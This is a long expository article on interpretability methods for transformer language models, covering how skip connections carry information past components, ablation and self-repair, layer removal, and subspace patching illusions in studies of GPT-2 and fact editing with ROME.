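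UNPACK also gives some evidence about how "Mary" reaches the name movers. When Chen, van Stein and Plaat traced these heads' values, induction heads were among the 100 strongest sources in only 24% of cases, duplicate-token heads in 10%, and previous-token heads in 9%. This is little evidence that the circuit's earlier heads rewrite the name before it reaches the name movers. But the ranking covers only attention heads after the first layer. It leaves out the embedding and the MLP blocks, whose scores would show how much of the name arrives unchanged.

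### Noise on the direct path

Even a full and exact score for pass-through can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer at Anthropic without any normalisation. Each of its logits is exactly the sum of three contributions:

logit = direct path + attention path + MLP path

The direct path carries the embeddings of the current token and its position straight to the output. In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path adds most to the score of " Mrs", the attention path to that of "ely", and the MLP path to that of "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

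For the token "IN", the largest weight on the direct path raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It probably exists because the model represents 4,096 tokens in a stream of only 256 numbers, which gives unrelated tokens overlapping directions. Turner and colleagues call such useless or harmful weights interference.

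To find out which weights matter, they estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w on the direct path, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of the token whose logit the weight changes. A large weight has little effect if p is already close to zero, and the other paths keep the probability of "utions" close to zero. The weight for "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When the weights were ranked by effectiveness instead of size, "E" came second, after "T", which follows "IN" more often.

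Size is sometimes informative. Turner and colleagues also replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, which computes the block's output through features. These are learned directions that tend to correspond to single concepts. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights to the output supported plausible Chinese continuations.

The direct path can also suppress a feature. One feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code, yet the direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Attention supplies similar input at line breaks and at other whitespace, and strong negative weights on the direct path keep the feature off at the other whitespace. An analyst who listed only the largest positive contributions would miss this suppression.

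## Ablation, and what happens when the skip connection itself is cut

A large contribution can turn out to be noise, so researchers often test a component by ablating it. They replace its output with some other value, run the rest of the model, and see how much the answer changes. The skip connection still adds the carried vector in full, so ablation measures the effect of what the component adds but doesn't measure the pass-through itself.

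### Zero, mean and resample

Ablation usually replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on a randomly drawn text. These replacements can give very different results. Suppose the carried vector adds 5 to a logit and a head adds 3, for a total of 8. If the head's average output would add 2 and its output on the drawn text would add −1, the three replacements give totals of 5, 7 and 4.

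| Replacement | Carried vector adds | Head adds | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 8 | |
| Zero | 5 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 7 | −1 |
| Resample | 5 | −1 | 4 | −4 |

Mean ablation gives the smallest effect here because it keeps what the head writes on most texts. The carried 5 appears in every row, but the table includes no test of it.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's usual value. Replacing activations with their average can be just as artificial. If the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is the centre, a state the model never produces. Resampling avoids impossible values for the single component, but the draws can vary a lot, so researchers need many of them.

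Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale. They gave models statements to judge as true or false, in pairs that differ only in the asserted fact. If a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, and the researcher inserts the value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m is the midpoint of a and a′

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. Suppose the activation is 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner. Setting the activation to 8 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which is the opposite signal at four times its normal strength, and +4 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. A researcher who thinks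 that setting the activation to zero deletes the neuron would misread both results.

### Why the carried vector stays

A block turns x into x + F(x). Ablation sets the block's output F(x) to zero and leaves x, while cutting the skip connection leaves only F(x). Each removes half of the routes through the network, but they remove very different amounts of information. At the twentieth block, ablation removes one block's output, while the cut removes the embedding and the outputs of all nineteen earlier blocks, except for whatever information F carries into its own output. After the cut, every later block receives a vector unlike any it received in training.

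That is why researchers seldom cut the skip connection in a trained model, and why rankings by ablation effect include only components.

Most of the evidence on removing skip connections comes from models trained without them. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) describes models built from the first 2, 6 or 10 layers of GPT-2 small, which had consistently lower training error when trained with skip connections than without. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites work on image transformers in which training failed without the skip connections around attention but was only modestly worse without those around the MLP blocks. It also cites a method that trains transformers with no skip connections or normalisation, using attention modified to keep signals from fading with depth. These models needed about five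 times as many training steps. In such a model, no information passes through in the strict sense, because the blocks themselves have to carry it.

The details of these results may not be stable. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) describes small language models that kept only the attention skip connections, only the MLP skip connections, or neither. At first, all three performed about equally badly, with a validation loss near 3.35 at 10 million parameters and 7.4 at 124 million. Further experiments showed that this shared failure depended on the model's implementation.

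Training experiments also can't isolate the information that a skip connection carries, because the same link carries the training signal backwards. A model may do badly without it because it never learned properly, rather than because it lacks x when it makes a prediction. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) reports a milder intervention that keeps both roles:

x_next = αx + F(x), with α above 0

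The experiments weakened the skip connection because the carried vector still represents the current token near the output, where the model has to predict the next one. They did this at one layer at a time in a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small, and didn't remove the connection completely because that had made training worse. When the model could learn where to weaken the connection, it came to favour the last layer, which was also the second-best choice when the layer was fixed in advance. But α shrinks the embedding and every earlier block's output by the same factor, so even this gentler ablation can't measure the effect of one carried vector separately from the others.

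### When either of two copies is enough

Ablation can also miss a cause that it does test. Suppose a later head can read the name "Mary" either from the original vector, which the skip connection has carried forward, or from a duplicate that an earlier head wrote beside it. If either copy is enough, removing just one won't change the answer, though removing both would.

Mueller explains the problem with a case from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a network, this can happen when two inputs drive a neuron to a level where further input makes little difference.

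When a skip connection carries information forward and an attention head also writes a duplicate of it, researchers usually test only the duplicate. They ablate the head that wrote it and find no effect, because a later head can still read the original. They rarely remove the original from the later head's input, so they can't discover that the later head could use either copy. As a result, the head that wrote the duplicate looks useless, and the carried copy doesn't appear in the results.

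Mueller also recommends adding a component's signal where it is absent to see whether the behaviour appears. This would suit a carried vector, because it can be added to the stream on another prompt without cutting the skip connection. If the behaviour appeared, that would show that the vector can produce it, but not that the model relies on the vector in the original prompt.

It is uncertain how often two causes are fully interchangeable. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a case of this in a large language model for causes that act at the same time. Several components usually contribute to a logit, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But researchers had found many cases of a related pattern, in which one cause suppresses another until the first is removed.

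### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how this changed the direct contributions of all later layers to the top answer's logit.

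In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. After the 23rd of the 32 layers, the size of the loss explained 92% of the variation in the response. Some of the response came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP blocks that lowered the top answer's score less than they normally do. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts of a network off, but this model was trained without it.

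McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show how an ablation can have no effect for opposite reasons:

y = x + f(x, u)

In the equation y = x + f(x, u), u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u and arrives by the skip connection, and f is what a later block writes. If f always writes −x, then y is zero whether or not the researcher removes x, because the block cancels it. If f instead writes nothing while x is intact but writes u when x is missing, then y is always u. Removing x still doesn't change y, even though the skip connection supplies all of y in the intact model. Ablation therefore gives the same result for a carried vector that supplies the whole output and for one that a later block completely erases.

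Self-repair is much less regular for single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured it in several model families by replacing individual heads' outputs with their outputs on other text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

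Part of this repair requires no component to respond. Removing a head often lowers the divisor of the final normalisation, as in the earlier example of a logit share, and this enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and the head sits where nothing else can react, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

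If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head lowers the divisor by 2%, then S/S′ is about 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The model seems to have compensated for nearly 40% of the head's effect, but it has only rescaled what the skip connections were already carrying.

How often the divisor falls depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with the mean, and 100% with zeros. Replacing a helpful head's output with zeros could even raise the right token's logit.

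Estimates of how much normalisation contributes to self-repair differ widely. Rushing and Nanda put it at about 30%, but they describe this both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. These are different quantities. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's effect and normalisation restores 30% of that effect, normalisation accounts for half of the repair. They capped extreme values and regard the figure as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's result, because the intervention swaps a neuron's value for its value on the opposite statement, which needn't shorten the stream.

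In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers lowered the gap between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the divisors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of the increase came from a real change in what the backups did.

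The usual scores were unlikely to find these heads in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank heads by the increase. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

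All of its candidates are attention heads, so a copy of the name on the skip connection wouldn't be on the list even if it were serving as a backup.

### Repair as released opposition

The word "repair" suggests that the model notices a loss and reacts to it. Ahmad and colleagues think that many of the responding parts were at work all along. They changed the dose to one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false signal in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A later part's contribution to the answer, E, followed a straight line:

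E = b + γλ

Here b is what the part contributes regardless of the dose, and γ is how strongly it responds to the dose. A part with a negative γ opposes the signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, the part opposes it less, which looks like compensation. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

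The direct path probably carries much of this influence. Later parts tended to respond more strongly when their input weights more closely matched the vector that the earlier neurons write (rank correlation 0.73). The match would be unlikely to predict the response if the blocks in between scrambled the vector. However, the match also tracked how much the later part contributed in the intact model, so it isn't specific to repair. All of these results come from one task, and the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-moving heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

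Some backup heads may respond to a later effect of ablation rather than to the missing vector itself. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two ways of removing retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Full ablation increased the contribution of selected backup heads. The increase disappeared when the experimenters subtracted the retrieval heads' output only from those later heads' inputs and left it in the stream for everything else. Heads that suppress copying did respond to this narrower cut. The suppressing heads therefore seem to read the retrieved information by the direct path, while the backup heads seem to react to some other consequence of its loss.

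Rushing and Nanda report a related experiment on the name movers. They gave the backup heads, which sit in later layers, the same stream that the main name movers read. This is equivalent to replacing everything in between with pass-through, and it made the backups start moving names. The stream therefore already contained the information the backups use before the main heads acted, and something the intermediate blocks wrote had suppressed the backups.

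### Removing whole layers

Removing a whole layer applies the same idea on a larger scale. If both of its blocks write zero, the layer's output equals its input, so removing it tests whether passing the input through unchanged is enough at that depth.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers skipped, folded or merged layers with limited harm on many tasks. Performance suffered more on mathematical problems with several steps. One of the studies found that models tolerate the loss of middle layers especially well, but need the first and last ones.

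Zhang and colleagues found middle layers more important. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B on school maths problems and made two kinds of cut. In one, they skipped an earlier layer and ran the rest of the model. In the other, they left the model intact, subtracted the vector that the earlier layer had written from a single later layer's input, and recomputed only that later layer. The second experiment cuts the direct path between two layers without cutting the skip connection for anything else, so it comes close to a test of pass-through. They measured

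disturbance = length of the change in the later layer's update / length of the original update

Both kinds of cut caused the largest disturbances when the earlier layer was in the middle of the network. Later layers evidently use what the middle layers write, and much of it reaches them through the skip connections.

This doesn't contradict the finding that models can often do without a middle layer. A later layer may write something quite different while the final answer stays the same, and the effect on the answer depends on the task. The size of the vector also matters, because subtracting a longer one tends to cause more disturbance whatever it contains. Zhang and colleagues did find that accuracy fell most when they removed heads that their measure associated with combining information, and these heads were most common in the middle layers.

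How much of a model can be removed also depends on how strictly researchers compare the outputs. Earlier estimates suggested that a model could skip more than 80% of its attention heads and 95% of its MLP neurons on a given input with little loss. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) compared all the next-token probabilities instead of only the chosen answer. They tested 13 models of up to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, removing progressively more of the connections in each model's graph.

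The error grew roughly in proportion to the number of connections removed, and no large set of connections could be removed without adding error. With about 30% of its connections left, OLMo2-7B generally kept its most likely next token, but it reproduced at most the top 20% of the probability distribution. Kervadec and colleagues warn that pruning often preserves the first choice while flattening the rest of the distribution, which can make generated text repetitive. They replaced removed connections with zeros, which may account for some of the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that compression does more harm as models get larger, so a small model's tolerance is a poor guide to a large model's.

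The skip connection is an edge in Kervadec's graph, and the procedure can remove it like any other, but it has little influence on the result. In a model with 32 heads, the last of 20 tokens has 641 incoming edges at each attention block, and only one is the skip connection. The procedure also removes the smallest edges first, and the vector carried by the skip connection is usually far longer than the one a head brings from a single token. The finding that computation is dense therefore mostly concerns how many attention edges a model needs in addition to the skip connection. Kervadec and colleagues had first tried the closeness score from Information Flow Routes, but it was a poor guide to which edges preserved the probabilities.

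If removing a layer leaves the model's answer unchanged, the model can produce that answer from x and the remaining layers. A later layer may compute the answer, so it need not already be present in x. The result also doesn't show that the removed layer did nothing in the intact model, because another part may have taken over after the removal.

### Attention residuals

Cutting pass-through is much easier in a model with Attention Residuals, which stores earlier vectors separately instead of adding them up. Each layer gives the stored vectors weights that depend on the text and add up to 1. The Block version saves memory by storing one summary for each group of layers, along with the embedding and the current state of the unfinished group.

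*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested such a model with 28 layers and 600 million parameters. Each of 200 short prompts listed people and associated words, then asked which of four words belonged to one of the people. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time by setting its weights to zero and scaling up the others so they again summed to 1. For instance, if the weights were 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, removing the first source would change the others to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375.

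| Source removed | Accuracy | Fall in log-probability of the right answer | Average weight in attention | Average weight in MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | | | |
| Embedding | 23.5% | 7.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Current state | 32.5% | 4.17 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Older groups | 47.0% | 1.80 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Most recent finished group | 54.5% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Without the embedding, the model did no better than guessing. Almost all of this effect came through the MLP blocks in the first third of the network. The older groups mattered only for attention in the last third, which suggests that late heads were retrieving stored information directly. The most recent finished group received up to a tenth of the weight, yet removing it had no detectable effect.

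Weights were therefore an unreliable guide to importance. In the MLP blocks, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current state but about five times the effect.

Javadov ran the same tests on an ordinary model of the same size, loaded into the Attention Residuals software with fixed weights that put 84% on the current state. Removing the embedding as a separate source lowered the log-probability by only 0.001. The model may still have used its embedding, because the current state also includes it. Withholding the current state from the blocks did much more damage, lowering accuracy from 56% to 30.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

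These numbers come from one trained model on an artificial task that it got right only about half the time. In its first four layers, the embedding and the current state are the only sources, so removing either one there gives the other all the weight. This drastic change may exaggerate the embedding's importance. Redundancy may also explain why removing the most recent group had no effect, since, as Javadov points out, other sources may have supplied the same information.

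### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections are the general form of the parallel residual streams in DeepSeek-V4. The model learns what each block reads, how the streams mix and where the block writes its result:

X_next = M X + w F(r X)

X holds the streams, r the reading weights, M the mixing matrix and w the writing weights. An ordinary model is the special case of one stream with every weight equal to 1. If a stream has a writing weight of zero and M leaves it unchanged, it is pure pass-through, even while the blocks change the other streams. A researcher can then replace that stream without changing the others.

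Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, did this in a model that fills in many masked tokens at once, using the text on both sides. The model had 16 layers, 337 million parameters and two streams. With the second stream, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the right tokens, was 5.7% lower than in an ordinary residual model. A single stream with adjustable writing strength lowered it by only 2.5%.

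After the first layer, one of the two streams kept changing while the other stayed much the same until about the middle of the network. In those layers, the stable stream received only 6% of the reading weight and 3% of the writing weight, so an analyst who ranked streams by these weights would have dismissed it.

To test whether the quiet stream held anything useful, Alimaskina and colleagues replaced its value in the ninth layer with its value from the end of the first. The loss rose by only 0.006 when they did this at visible tokens and by 0.004 at masked ones. For comparison, replacing the whole two-stream design with an ordinary residual stream raises the loss by 0.066. The early vector was therefore nearly as good as the current one. Shuffling the vectors between positions did more harm, and restoring each position's own early vector undid at least 95% of it. This shows that the stream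 was preserving information specific to each position, which later layers needed.

Meanwhile, the masked positions collected information from the visible words. The researchers hid a visible word that had helped the model fill in a masked one, then restored parts of the original run to see what repaired the prediction. Restoring the changing stream at the masked position recovered 6% of the loss when done in the second layer and 89% when done in the ninth.

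Later layers then began to read the quiet stream again. After the thirteenth layer, overwriting both streams at visible positions with the quiet stream's contents raised the loss by only 0.010, while overwriting both with the changing stream's contents raised it by 0.148. At that depth, the quiet stream was the more useful of the two at those positions, even though earlier layers had used it least.

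The first layer had already rewritten the original embedding, so the embedding itself did not pass through unchanged. The test of how information moved between words used only pairs in which hiding one word had hurt the prediction of the other. A separate model with a billion parameters went through the same stages, but in that model both streams at the masked positions held useful information from the visible words.

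The pattern was weaker in models that predict text from left to right, as most chatbots do. With three or four streams, these models also kept one close to its early state, but read it more in the middle layers and began changing it sooner. With two streams, they read it throughout.

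## When a bypassed component seems to carry the information

Replacing a whole stream, or everything a block writes, changes many pieces of information at once. Researchers often use subspace patching to find where a model stores one piece, replacing only the part of a vector that lies along a single direction. This method can make an MLP block seem to hold information that bypassed it through the skip connection.

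### Patching along one direction

Let h be a block's neuron activations on one prompt, h′ its activations on another, and v a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The product v · h measures how far h extends along v. Patching along v gives

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

The activations now have the same component along v as they did on the other prompt, and their components orthogonal to v are unchanged.

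Researchers seldom know in advance which v to use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts v step by step until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. The search is scored only on the answer, so it can return any direction that produces the intended answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

The patch can work only if the two prompts differ along v and a change along v affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Suppose that an MLP block's activations include two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other:

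- Direction u tracks the information, but the block's output matrix ignores it, so it affects nothing downstream.
- Direction w would change the model's answer, but the activations extend equally far along it on both prompts.

If the prompts differ by 2 along u and by 0 along w, then they differ by 2/√2 = √2 along v = (u + w)/√2. Patching along v therefore adds √2 · v, which is u + w.

| What the researcher patches | Change along u | Change along w | Does the output change? |
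|---|---|---|---|
| Only u | 2 | 0 | No |
| Only w | 0 | 0 | No |
| v = (u + w)/√2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The whole MLP | 2 | 0 | No |

Switching between the two prompts never moves the activations along w, so the patch has created an effect that the block doesn't have in either run. Checking the size of the patch wouldn't reveal this, because its length of √2 is less than the natural difference of 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about learned patches in general.

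Pass-through makes such pairs of directions likely. An MLP block reads the residual stream, so its neurons pick up information that is only passing from an earlier component to a later one. In GPT-2 small, the block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so its output matrix ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity. Some of the information will usually fall in those dimensions, which supplies u. The same matrix can write in almost any direction of the stream, including the one the later component reads, which supplies w. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in most MLP blocks that sit between two communicating components.

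### The experiment on names

They tested this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. In that model, the S-inhibition heads write whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers read that information. The ninth layer's MLP block lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". A successful patch reverses the position signal, so the model answers "John" instead of "Mary". They measured

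drop = 1 − (logit difference after patching) / (logit difference before)

A drop of 0% means no effect, and one above 100% means that the wrong name usually comes out ahead.

| What they patched at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
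| Part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after the ninth layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part that the name movers' queries ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The third row shows the results of their main test for telling a real direction from an illusory one. They split the learned direction into a part that can affect later components and a part that can't, then patch along the first part alone. If the direction is real, removing the second part should make little difference. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly favoured the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect barely changed.

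A second test measures the MLP's output along the direction that steers the name movers' attention. This output hardly differed between the two name orders before the patch, but differed strongly after it.

They also replaced the trained MLP weights with random ones, scaled so that the output had the usual size, and searched for a direction in the random block's neurons. Adding the resulting change to the real block's output lowered the logit difference even more than the original patch did. Random weights contain nothing GPT-2 learned about names, so the position information must have come from the stream the block reads.

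### Why the residual stream is safer

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead of inside a single block. When a researcher patches an MLP's neurons, the skip connection still carries the original information past them. After a complete layer, the stream contains all of the model's information at that position, so nothing at that position can bypass the patch.

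The stream is harder to test, because every direction in it is visible to at least one later component. As a stand-in for all later components, the test used the three name movers' queries, which together read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The learned direction closely matched the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and random directions would score about 0.03.

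Patching the stream doesn't show which component wrote the information, though, because it also replaces whatever passed through the layer unchanged. To find the source, Makelov and colleagues measured each component's output along the learned direction. This value differed between the two name orders only for the S-inhibition heads.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows their advice and adds a safeguard. Its method divides the stream into parts that vary as independently as possible, instead of looking for the part with the largest patching effect. In the example above, the activations vary only along u, so any change along u + w comes with an equal change along u − w. A method that looks for independent parts would therefore not separate those two directions.

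### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions will be common but reject the word "illusion". The inputs and the earlier layers determine how a block's activations vary, and that variation can include dimensions that the output matrix maps to zero. A direction that the model uses may therefore have a large component in those dimensions, and so fail the test.

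Their argument uses Makelov's own toy network, which turns an input x into three neurons with values (x, 0, x) and returns twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always x, and the third neuron carries it. But patching along the sum of the first two neurons changes the output just as well as patching the third. If x is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5.

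Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third neuron, which actually carries the information. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test seems to reject the true explanation.

That result arises because the patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of only about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov's code rescales the vector, and say that this would make the apparent illusion larger. In fact, rescaling restores the whole effect, and the output becomes 5. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, and both candidates reduce to it. The example therefore proves that an illusory direction can pass the test, but not that the test rejects real ones. In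 GPT-2, whose MLP output has 768 dimensions, the test can separate more cases.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, whereas their own search in the residual stream flipped about 70%. They correctly point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads normally share the position signal, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer alone.

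The two groups largely agree about what GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues found that the position information in the stream rose sharply in the ninth layer. Patching the stream flipped about 11% of answers before that layer and 69% after it. Patching the attention block's output flipped about 48%, so attention supplied most of the increase. They too concluded that the MLP blocks carry little or none of the position information.

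They disagree about how to describe the MLP. Patching along (u + w)/√2 moves w by 1, and patching along (u − w)/√2 moves it by −1. One could therefore describe the MLP as holding two copies of the information whose effects cancel, and say that subspace patching has correctly found one of them. Either description fits the mathematics, and Makelov and colleagues concede that choosing different axes in the toy network makes the illusory direction look like the real one.

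They still think cancelling copies are the less likely explanation. Strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in one MLP block after another, and treating heads and MLP blocks as separate units has worked well in other studies. The random-weights experiment is better evidence than either argument, because a description that fits an untrained block equally well doesn't explain what the model learned.

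The closest thing to a published response is the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. The conference version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset, which is close to one of the reply's criticisms. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result of the experiment on names, because its final tests used new names and sentence patterns.

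*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes artificial changes that leave behaviour unchanged from those that activate hidden pathways. By this standard, moving u is harmless but moving w is not. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats the illusion as a special case of a broader problem, in which a search exploits accidental geometric relationships between directions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where the correct verdict is known, so researchers can score methods for detecting misleading patches.

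### Where a model stores a fact, and where an edit works

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes much less likely.
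3. Restore one saved vector, at one layer and token, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

Recovery alone doesn't show which block supplied the fact, so Meng and colleagues also disabled the MLP or attention blocks' response to the restored vector. Their results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name.

They then edited facts in those blocks with a method called ROME, which changes the MLP's output matrix W to

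W + abᵀ

For neuron activations x, the edit adds (b · x) a to the block's output. The method sets b so that b · x is 1 for the subject and usually small for anything else. It sets a so that the new output leads the model to the new answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the middle blocks store the facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, undermined that inference by showing that tracing results hardly predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit at the traced layer doesn't show that the layer is necessary or better than others, or that stronger tracing scores lead to better edits.

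Makelov and colleagues explain this with the same two ingredients as before. A ROME edit needs information in the block's neurons that identifies the subject and a way to write a vector that changes the answer. The block need not have stored the original fact. The residual stream carries information about the subject past many MLP blocks, so an edit to any of them can use it to write a new answer. The subject must remain identifiable, but its vector need not stay exactly the same.

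In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 40 pairs of facts, patching along a learned direction in the MLP changed the recalled fact in many layers. Patching the whole block, or only the part of the direction that the output matrix reads, had almost no effect. The same paper also shows that any such patch has a matching ROME-style edit, which makes the same change to the block's output at that token.

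Going the other way, they approximated real ROME edits with a slightly more general kind of patch, and the two behaved very similarly in layers 20 to 35, counting from 0. They scored success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the change achieved:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Removing the part of the patch's direction that the output matrix maps to zero brought every score below 0.001. So the edits depended on subject information that the block contained but didn't normally pass on.

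This is good evidence that an edit can work in a block that doesn't store the fact. It is weaker evidence about the layers that tracing identifies, because ROME is commonly applied at layer 17 by default in this model, just outside the range where the match was close. Wu and colleagues also object that the search for patches used only one pair of facts at a time. A direction found this way may only force one particular answer and not work for other facts.

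### Other explanations for the gap

Tracing may be too unstable to identify a single layer. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. They examined only a few facts, but such shifts would weaken any link between tracing and editing even if MLP blocks did store facts. *Moir* (2026) found that training a Qwen3 model to follow instructions moved the traced peak from layer 8 to layer 14.

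An edit may also override a fact instead of replacing it. When Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born, words associated with South Africa first appeared among the logit lens's top ten predictions at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, but it fits Makelov's account, in which the edit adds a new route to the answer.

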